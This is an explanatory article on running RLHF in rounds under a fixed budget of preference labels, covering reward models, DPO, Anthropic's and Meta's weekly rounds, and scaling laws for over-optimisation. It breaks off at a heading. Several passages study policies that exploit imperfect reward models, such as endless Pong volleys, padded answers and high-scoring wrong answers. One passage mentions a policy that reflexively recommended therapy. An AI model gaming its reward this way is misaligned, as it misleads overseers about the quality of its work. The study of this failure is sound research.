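# Training reward models and policies in rounds with a fixed budget of preference labels

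## The problem: a fixed number of comparisons and a model to train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use it for qualities such as tone or tact, which nobody knows how to write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The preferences are the expensive part, and a team often knows before it starts how many it can afford. It then has to train the best model it can with that number.

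In an example from Lambert, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. That text is the prompt. One response curtly tells them to practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single quick run-through before bed. A rater picks the second. This choice is one preference label, and the request for it is one query. The rater is the oracle, the source whose labels are treated as correct. A second model can replace human raters as the oracle. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The starting policy is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

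The label means only that the rater judged the warmer reply better than the other one, and it may still be incorrect or bad. Comparisons are appealing partly because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add in *RLHF Workflow* that raters struggle to give accurate scores on an absolute scale but can usually choose between two options.

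### From labels to a reward

Raters disagree with each other, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. Dong and colleagues therefore define the oracle as a probability: for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ there is some chance that $y_1$ wins, and each query returns one random draw. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption about that chance, gives every response a numerical reward $r$ and makes the chance depend on the difference:

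$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the warm reply has a reward of 2 and the curt one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)=1/(1+0.368)\approx 0.73$, so raters pick the warm reply about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability as 2 and 1, so comparisons determine only the difference between the rewards of two responses to a prompt, not their absolute values.

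The assumption is a simplification. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that a single number averages over everyone who gave feedback, and the average may match no actual person. If half the raters always prefer a warm reply and half always prefer a brief one, the two replies get equal rewards, although no rater is indifferent between them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference but keep it as a useful approximation, as is common in the field.

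Nobody observes $r$ directly. A reward model $r_\phi$, a network with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates it from the labels. Writing $y^w$ for the winner and $y^l$ for the loser of each labelled pair, developers choose $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-r_\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the reward margin, the difference in predicted reward between the two responses. A pair ranked correctly with a margin of 1 adds 0.31 to the sum. A tie adds 0.69, and a pair ranked incorrectly by 1 adds 1.31, so the pairs the model gets wrong influence training the most.

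Each label answers a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit, and 20,000 labels carry at most 2,500 bytes. That is little information from which to learn what people like. To the extent that it is enough, it is because the reward model starts from a trained language model. Dong and colleagues take a fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score, so the labels only have to adjust a network that already represents the difference between a curt sentence and a kind one.

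A reward model saves labels because, once fitted, it can score any number of new responses without another query. Chaudhari and colleagues assume, without proof, that as labels accumulate, the reward model's errors should shrink faster than a policy's, since judging responses is usually easier to learn than writing them. They also acknowledge that the labels cover very few of the possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are about $10^{450}$ possible sequences of a hundred tokens. The labelled responses are a tiny fraction of these, and the reward model often assigns the wrong score to unfamiliar ones.

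### From a reward to a policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest predicted reward. Because the predictions are trustworthy only near the responses that received labels, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

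The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from the trained policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that $\pi_0$ would rarely have produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. If $\beta$ is too low, the result is over-optimisation, where the policy's predicted reward keeps rising after the oracle's rating of it has stopped rising.

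This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and rescales them:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose the starting policy gives only the two replies to the panicking speaker, each half the time, and the warm reply's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the warm reply 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ it almost never gives the curt reply. For real language models, the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Training instead samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well.

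Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives the two-line derivation. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. One can then replace $r_\phi$ in the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ and train the policy directly by gradient descent on that loss. This replacement is called the policy's implicit reward, and it is high for responses that the policy has become more likely to produce than the starting policy was. Dong and colleagues note that, with perfect optimisation, DPO and the two-stage method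 reach the same policy. DPO saves computation and tuning but still needs the preference labels.

### The budget problem

The three-step recipe spends all its labels at once, on responses from the starting policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pipeline is rarely a single pass in production. The reason is how far the policy moves from its starting point during training. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which the average ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the starting policy's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during training. By then, a reward model fitted only to the old responses has little relevant data for judging new ones. The remedy is to collect on-policy labels, which are labels on responses from the current policy, in rounds. Each round consists of generating responses, querying the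 oracle, updating the reward model and updating the policy.

Let $B$ be the query budget, the total number of queries allowed. The designer chooses the number of rounds $K$, the number of labels $n_k$ in each round and an acquisition rule, which decides which pairs of responses go to the oracle. If $\pi_K$ is the policy after the last round and $r^*$ the reward that underlies the oracle's choices, the problem is

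$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_K(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad n_1+n_2+\dots+n_K=B.$$

Every choice in a round may depend on all the labels so far. Chaudhari and colleagues call the expectation the performance of a policy. Since $r^*$ is unavailable, experimenters need a substitute. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use a win rate, which is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, that the oracle prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. Their oracle is a gold reward model, a larger, fixed reward model that stands in for the human raters. They have 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each, so $K$ is 1 if all the labels are spent on the starting policy's responses, about 8 with retraining after every 25,600 labels, and 3,125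 with updates after every 64.

The objective depends only on the final policy, so it doesn't reward good responses during training. In many familiar problems of learning by trial, the choices made along the way also matter. A news site that tests headlines on its readers, for example, is harmed by every bad headline it shows. A rater on an hourly wage loses nothing by reading a bad response, so a procedure may show the oracle odd or clumsy text whenever the label will help train the reward model. Asghari and colleagues use this freedom. When they evaluate a policy, it always takes the likeliest next token, but when they generate responses to compare, it draws each token from the five likeliest. Otherwise it would write the same response twice and the comparison would be worthless. A procedure has less freedom when the labels come from customers, as when a chatbot shows its users two answers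 and asks which they like, because the responses shown during training are then also the product.

Ranking every pair correctly is not the aim either. Zhao and Jun (2026) adopt that target in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, and they criticise earlier work for measuring a suboptimality gap, the largest shortfall on any prompt between the best response and the one the learned policy picks. They object that a reward model could find the best of three responses and still misrank the other two. This objection is fair if the reward model is the end product. If the reward model exists only to train a policy, confusing two poor responses matters to the extent that the policy still produces them, which it may well do early in training.

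Teams also buy annotations other than preference labels. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between example answers for supervised fine-tuning and data for the reinforcement stage. They found that on most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best performance spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range. This result concerns a different division, made once and in advance, and does not carry over to the division among rounds. Here, the starting policy is given and $B$ covers only preference labels.

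### Labels, computation and time

Wang and colleagues also give the plainest argument for counting labels rather than anything else. They put human annotation at 50 cents to a dollar per example and training computation at 0.002 to 0.03 cents, a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. Lambert's estimate for 2026 is higher, at a dollar or more for one piece of human preference data and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, paid less, between 10 and 70 cents a pair, for labels that took annotators from ten seconds to five minutes each. Labels that need expert judgement are likely to cost more. Zhao and Jun give medical assistance as an example of a safety-critical use in which each label may require specialist knowledge and careful thought.

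Lambert estimates that a frontier model can supply a label for less than a cent, which weakens the case for rationing labels but doesn't eliminate it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but biased, and a policy trained on biased labels will pick up the bias. Many teams mix the two sources, so their budget is an amount of money rather than a number of labels. In a worked example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and a label from a model under human guidance costs 5 cents. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels.

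Computation is cheap compared with human labels only if the number of rounds is moderate. If a team retrains from scratch in every round on all the labels so far, and the rounds are equal in size, each label passes through training $(K+1)/2$ times on average. At the highest training cost in Wang and colleagues' range, computation costs under 0.2 cents per label with ten rounds and about 47 cents with 3,125 rounds. The latter is as much as the label itself, not counting the cost of generating responses. Asghari and colleagues call frequent retraining computationally onerous for this reason, and instead adjust the existing models a little after each batch.

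Within a round, computation can stand in for labels. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses and send only two to the oracle. The reward model scores all sixteen, and the policy learns from the best and the worst as well as from the labelled pair. They then sample sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and train on those using only the reward model's scores, which brings the total to 32 generated responses per label. A theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), derives a bound on the error that is lowest with one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible, given a fixed number of sampled responses that each take the same computation. This result does not rule out sampling sixteen responses per prompt here, because it treats computation as the scarce resource and does not account for selecting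 the best and worst of a group, which is why the sixteen are sampled.

Time is a separate constraint, and money does not always relieve it. Liu and colleagues had fewer than twenty annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. At that pace, 20,000 labels take seven to ten weeks, and 200,000 take well over a year. Rounds add waiting, because the oracle cannot judge responses from a policy that has not finished training. Lambert says a typical smaller contract with a commercial supplier, worth about 500,000 dollars, runs for six weeks with a delivery each week, and in subjects such as mathematics and coding the buyer has to reserve raters weeks ahead. A team that trains a new policy after each delivery gets about six rounds from such a contract. If a training run finishes a week late, the raters spend that week comparing responses from the old policy.

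## The loop of querying, reward modelling and policy training

In the simplest version of the loop, a team keeps every label it has bought and uses all of them to fit the reward model in each round. With $D$ for the collection of labelled pairs, the procedure is:

```
D ← empty
π ← π₀
for k = 1, ..., K:
    sample prompts
    generate two or more responses to each prompt with π
    choose n_k pairs of responses with the acquisition rule
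    query the oracle once for each pair and add the labels to D
    fit the reward model r_φ to D
    train π for a high score on r_φ, with the KL penalty
return π
```

### One round, step by step

The prompts can come from a fixed list or from the raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models. At each turn the crowdworker saw two responses, chose one and continued the conversation from there, so a typical conversation gave about four labels. The chosen response became part of the next prompt, so a better policy also led to different prompts. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, annotators wrote the prompts too. Meta asked for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later.

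Keeping the two responses different gets harder during training, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of responses a policy gives. Bai and colleagues therefore generated responses with several versions of the policy at once. Meta took the two responses from different models and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If an old version is paired with a new one, the labels that train the reward model also show which version the raters prefer, so the team gets an evaluation without extra queries.

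The simplest acquisition rule picks pairs at random. Under any rule, some queries produce nothing usable. Bai and colleagues asked raters how strongly they preferred the chosen response and left out every pair with the weakest rating. The raters had already spent time on those pairs, so the dataset sizes understate the number of queries.

Policy training can use many more prompts than the raters saw. Bai and colleagues had about 140,000 comparisons before they began their weekly rounds. They trained policies on 137,000 prompts from that data and another 369,000 that a language model generated by imitating the crowdworkers.

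The panicking speaker example shows why a second round might help. In the first round, raters compare warm replies with curt ones, and the reward model learns to score warm replies higher. The trained policy then writes only warm replies, perhaps with four paragraphs of reassurance and no advice. No rater has seen such a reply, and the reward model may well give it the highest score. In the second round, raters compare it with a shorter reply, and their labels correct the reward model's error.

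### Offline, periodic and online training

Asghari and colleagues define three main variants of the loop, which differ in how many labels a team collects before it updates the models and in whether it then starts again from scratch.

Offline RLHF is the usual three-step procedure, with $K=1$ and all labels collected on the starting policy's responses. In periodic RLHF, the team collects a fixed number of labels each period, fits a new reward model to all the labels so far, and trains a new policy starting from $\pi_0$. That policy generates the responses for the next period. In online RLHF, the team slightly updates the current reward model and then the current policy after each batch of 64 labels, without restarting either.

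Restarting takes more computation, but it limits the damage from a bad round. If the policy from the third round has learned a strange behaviour, the fourth policy doesn't start with it, and the labels on the strange responses help the next reward model penalise it. An online policy keeps such behaviour until later updates remove it.

Even offline training can need the oracle again at the end, to choose which version of the policy to keep. Asghari and colleagues saved the offline policy after every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 labels in batches of 64, this gives about twenty versions. Their oracle was a gold reward model, so comparing them required no human labels. With human raters, one judgement per prompt for each version would take about 20,000 queries, a tenth of the training budget.

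The word "online" has several meanings in this literature. Bai and colleagues used it for models that they retrained from scratch about once a week, a usage they noted was unconventional. Dong and colleagues call a method offline if it cannot query the oracle during training. That makes reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model offline, even though the policy generates new responses throughout. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes "iterative" RLHF, with large batches between updates, from a sequential version that updates the policy after every pair. The sequential version is mostly of theoretical interest for language models because each update takes a lot of compute. In the terms used here, the weekly procedures of Anthropic and Meta are periodic.

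### Robots and Atari games

Before the loop was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Raters compared two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the team discarded the pairs that raters couldn't judge.

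Three processes ran at the same time. One trained the policy on the predicted reward, one sent pairs of clips to the rater, and one continually fitted the reward model to the labels. No round had a definite end, so the procedure was closer to online than to periodic training. Unlike the version of Asghari and colleagues, it reused old labels to train the reward model. For the Atari games, it cycled through the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence once many had been collected.

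The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. Their average, after rescaling, gave the reward. The chance of preferring a clip followed the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward summed over the clip, except that the team assumed raters answer at random 10% of the time. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sums, the predicted chance becomes

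$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05.$$

The predicted probability of either preference stays between 5% and 95%, so a rater's mistake on an obvious pair adds at most $-\log 0.05\approx 3$ to the loss. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the loss from such a mistake grows without limit as the gap between the two predicted rewards widens.

The acquisition rule also used the ensemble. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent for labelling those on which the networks' predictions varied the most. If the three networks predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the first clip wins, the variance is high and the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero and the pair ranks last, even though the answer is unpredictable. They called this rule a crude approximation to choosing the most valuable query. When they replaced it with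 random choice, performance on some tasks improved.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right or balancing a pendulum, and on seven Atari games. Each task has a built-in score, which the agent never saw. The experimenters used this score to measure performance. They also used it to build a synthetic oracle that always prefers the clip with the higher score, so they could compare human labels with perfectly accurate ones.

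On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched those trained directly on the true score, and agents trained with 1,400 did slightly better. The paper suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, but they did much better on one task, a four-legged robot called Ant. Raters had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a better guide than the true score's bonus for standing.

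The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, the agents learned substantially on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the true score. Human labels usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. (The paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels for Atari, as it does for robotics. This is probably a mistake, since its results refer to 3,300 labels and its ablations to 5,500.) The paper attributes the weaker results from human labels to rater error, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the labels on a few situations. On Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, they did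 better than agents trained on the true score. An agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, but raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

These comparisons between humans and the synthetic oracle are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of three or five runs. Also, one of the authors labelled two of the robotics tasks because time was short.

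Contractors answered each query in three to five seconds, so labelling for a task took between half an hour and five hours. The team also taught behaviour for which no score existed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour, and a driving agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Training an Atari agent took about 25 dollars of computation, while 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were similar, using fewer labels would have saved little if it required much more computation.

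The most relevant result for a team with a fixed budget comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method. The experimenters collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, with about the same total (700 for robotics and around 5,000 for Atari), and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a form of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, so the policy was trained on that part alone.

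This is good evidence for interleaving labels with training, but the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. The early clips in these experiments came from an agent that moved at random. A fine-tuned language model already gives sensible answers, so labels on its first responses are probably more useful than labels on those early clips.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues brought the loop to chatbots with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They collected three sets of comparisons:

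| Set | Source of the responses | Helpfulness labels | Red-teaming labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model without reinforcement learning | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The reward model's favourite among, most often, 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

In the red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse of the two.

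The team collected the third set because they had seen the reward model fail. They split their earlier labels in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a policy on one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues concluded that the labels included too few responses as good as the ones the policy was now writing. The KL penalty did little to prevent the problem. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52.5% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

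Each week, the team used its best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed them with the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained new policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained only on the first two sets. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test with the same settings and an equal number of labels. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on about 15,000 helpfulness labels from each of the three sets to the one trained on the 44,000 from the base set.

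This is nearly the comparison a team with a fixed budget would want, but a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected that crowdworker quality had probably improved. If so, later labels would have been better regardless of which responses they compared.

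The value of new rounds also depends on which response raters are asked to choose. Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team traced this to over-optimisation on the red-teaming data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the reward model's training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More rounds with the same instructions would probably have added few such examples. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

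*Llama 2* describes a larger effort, in which Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Meta used these labels to train five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, it gathered labels on the latest policy's responses to keep the reward model accurate.

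For most of these versions, Meta trained the policy by sampling several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest predicted reward. At first, each version learned only from responses that the previous version had written. By the third version, the policy had become worse at writing rhyming poems, even though it was improving overall. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

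Later labels were also harder to learn from. As the policy improved, the two responses in each pair became more alike, and annotators rated a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". On helpfulness comparisons, Meta's final reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one response was significantly better, but 54.7% of the time in those close cases, which is close to chance. Bai and colleagues saw a smaller drop. Their final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the base set, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the weekly rounds. On-policy labels cover the distinctions that the policy still has to learn, but each one may be noisier than a first-round label.

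The final policy in *Llama 2* beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Human evaluators, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest model to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties. *Llama 2* does not show how much the rounds contributed to these results, because successive versions also differed in the number of labels, the prompts and eventually the training algorithm, and Meta did not train a policy on the same number of labels collected all at once.

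Both projects are old, so they are weak evidence of what developers do today. Lambert's more recent description of contracts with weekly deliveries suggests that companies still buy preference labels in batches. But a buyer can receive weekly batches without retraining between them, so this doesn't show whether developers still train in rounds.

### Iterative DPO

DPO can also run in rounds. In each round, the team trains the policy directly on all the labels so far, uses the new policy to generate more pairs, and sends these to the oracle for labelling. The policy's implicit reward replaces the separate reward model, so reward modelling and policy training become a single step.

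*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this with two policies. The main policy is the best one that the labels so far support, and the second provides informative responses to compare with it. If the team already has a large and varied set of labels, the starting policy can serve as the second policy. Otherwise, the second policy should differ from the main one where the reward is most uncertain, while staying reasonably close to it in KL divergence. Nobody can compute that uncertainty exactly for a large network, so Xiong, Dong and colleagues suggest simpler substitutes. One is to sample $n$ responses from the main policy and take the one that a reward model ranks highest. The KL divergence of this best-of-$n$ policy from the main policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for $n=8$, so its responses stay fairly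 close to the main policy's.

Xiong and colleagues gave the offline and iterative methods 77,000 labelled pairs each. The offline methods learned from pairs collected in advance. The iterative method started with 25,000 of these and used the other 52,000 labels on responses generated during training. The policy had 3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 13 billion supplied the labels. The researchers report that their methods significantly outperformed offline DPO. Their test avoids a weakness of Anthropic's because the gold reward model stayed the same throughout, but it used simulated preferences and a small policy.

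Dong and colleagues developed a version of this procedure that others could reproduce with public data. They could not afford human labels in each round, so they replaced the raters with models trained on public preference datasets. One was an ordinary reward model. The other, which they call a preference model, takes both responses together as input and outputs the letter A or B. It doesn't score each response separately, so it isn't tied to the Bradley-Terry model. They shuffled the order of the responses in training so that it wouldn't learn to favour a position. On a public benchmark, the preference model was right on 94.7% of reasoning comparisons, against 86.4% for the reward model. Both were right on only about 65% of difficult chat comparisons.

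Dong and colleagues say that online iterative training is widely reported to beat offline training by a large margin. Part of that margin does not come from new human labels. In their own recipe, people gave all their judgements before the first round. They also cite earlier work in which iterative methods beat offline ones even though the extra labels came from a reward model fitted to the same offline data. Like Chaudhari and colleagues, they suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy and can therefore usefully judge the policy's new responses.

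Offline DPO is a weak baseline because it learns only from the responses in its dataset, which often come from other models. Reinforcement learning against a reward model trains the policy on its own responses, even if the team never queries the oracle again. Moving from offline to iterative DPO therefore adds both fresh responses and fresh labels, while a team that already trains against a reward model gains only the labels from adding rounds and should probably expect a smaller improvement.

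## Over-optimisation and what to carry from round to round

A preference label is most useful while the policy still writes responses like the two the oracle compared, but training soon moves the policy away from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this shift and argues that a single round may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels, because they all compare responses from the starting policy. The paper corrects for the shift by reweighting the old labels, which requires no new queries.

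Training shifts the policy towards responses with high predicted reward, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Training the policy harder can increase the share of overrated responses in its output.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton illustrate this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They sampled $n$ answers from a policy and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest, using a much larger gold reward model as the ground truth. With $n=10$ the winner was "A sponge", with a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With $n=30$ it was a muddled sentence about stirring liquid, with a predicted reward of 0.65 and a gold reward of −0.15. From 100 to 1,000 samples it was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.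 At 30,000 samples an answer about potholes won, and the gold reward model scored that one well. Results for one question are this erratic, and the clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

Part of the loss is ordinary noise. Suppose the predicted reward $\hat r$ is the gold reward $r$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed around zero. The average gold reward of responses with a given prediction is then

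$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\hat r]=\hat r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, a response with a predicted reward of 2 has a gold reward of 1.6 on average. The prediction is too high, but responses with higher predictions are still better on average, so noise like this cannot make the gold reward fall.

The gold reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse on responses unlike the labelled ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer was better in every labelled pair, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps adding text after it has stopped helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. A second round of labels can correct such an error, as with the overlong reassurance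 for the panicking speaker.

### How far one set of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 6 billion, both from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and then optimised the policy against each of them without a KL penalty. For distance from the starting policy they used $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, since Bai and colleagues had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to it. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

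$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method, and the starting policy has a reward of 0. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ sampling using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

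Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. With the made-up values $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the gold reward reaches its peak of 0.90 at a KL divergence of about 20, and by a divergence of about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Lowering $b$ to 0.15 would raise the peak reward to 1.55, so even a modest reduction in $b$ is valuable. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$.

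More labels also led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, though the constants changed less smoothly with the number of labels than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. More passes over the same labels made little difference. On held-out pairs, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The threshold of 2,000 probably doesn't carry over to other models. Gao and colleagues say their finding that larger reward models need about as many labels as smaller ones to do noticeably better than chance contradicts some of their other internal findings.

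A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy ended at a lower divergence, but its gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak, but raising the peak takes a better reward model.

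The same curve shape has appeared outside the GPT-3 models, which are long obsolete. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In his lecture slides, Lambert says this pattern recurs in RLHF runs, with the training reward still climbing and the run looking healthy while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

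### What extra rounds should add

The formula also gives a prediction for training in rounds. Suppose that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model fitted to responses from wherever the last round ended. Adding up the gains gives

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k),$$

so $k$ rounds add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward at the same total distance. With the made-up values above and $d=4.5$, one round gives 0.90 and four rounds give 2.14. The term with $a$ doesn't change. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that new rounds don't help against ordinary noise, only against the errors that grow with distance.

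The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. It therefore implies that the total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, if each round stops at its own peak. This can't hold indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues say that it holds only up to some unknown number of rounds. A fixed budget poses a more basic problem, because $a$ and $b$ can stay the same only if every round's reward model is as good as one trained in a single round with the whole budget, and dividing the budget leaves each round with fewer new labels. If a team split 8,000 labels evenly over four rounds, the first reward model would get 2,000, which is about the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to learn anything.

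### Four rounds of 1,000 labels

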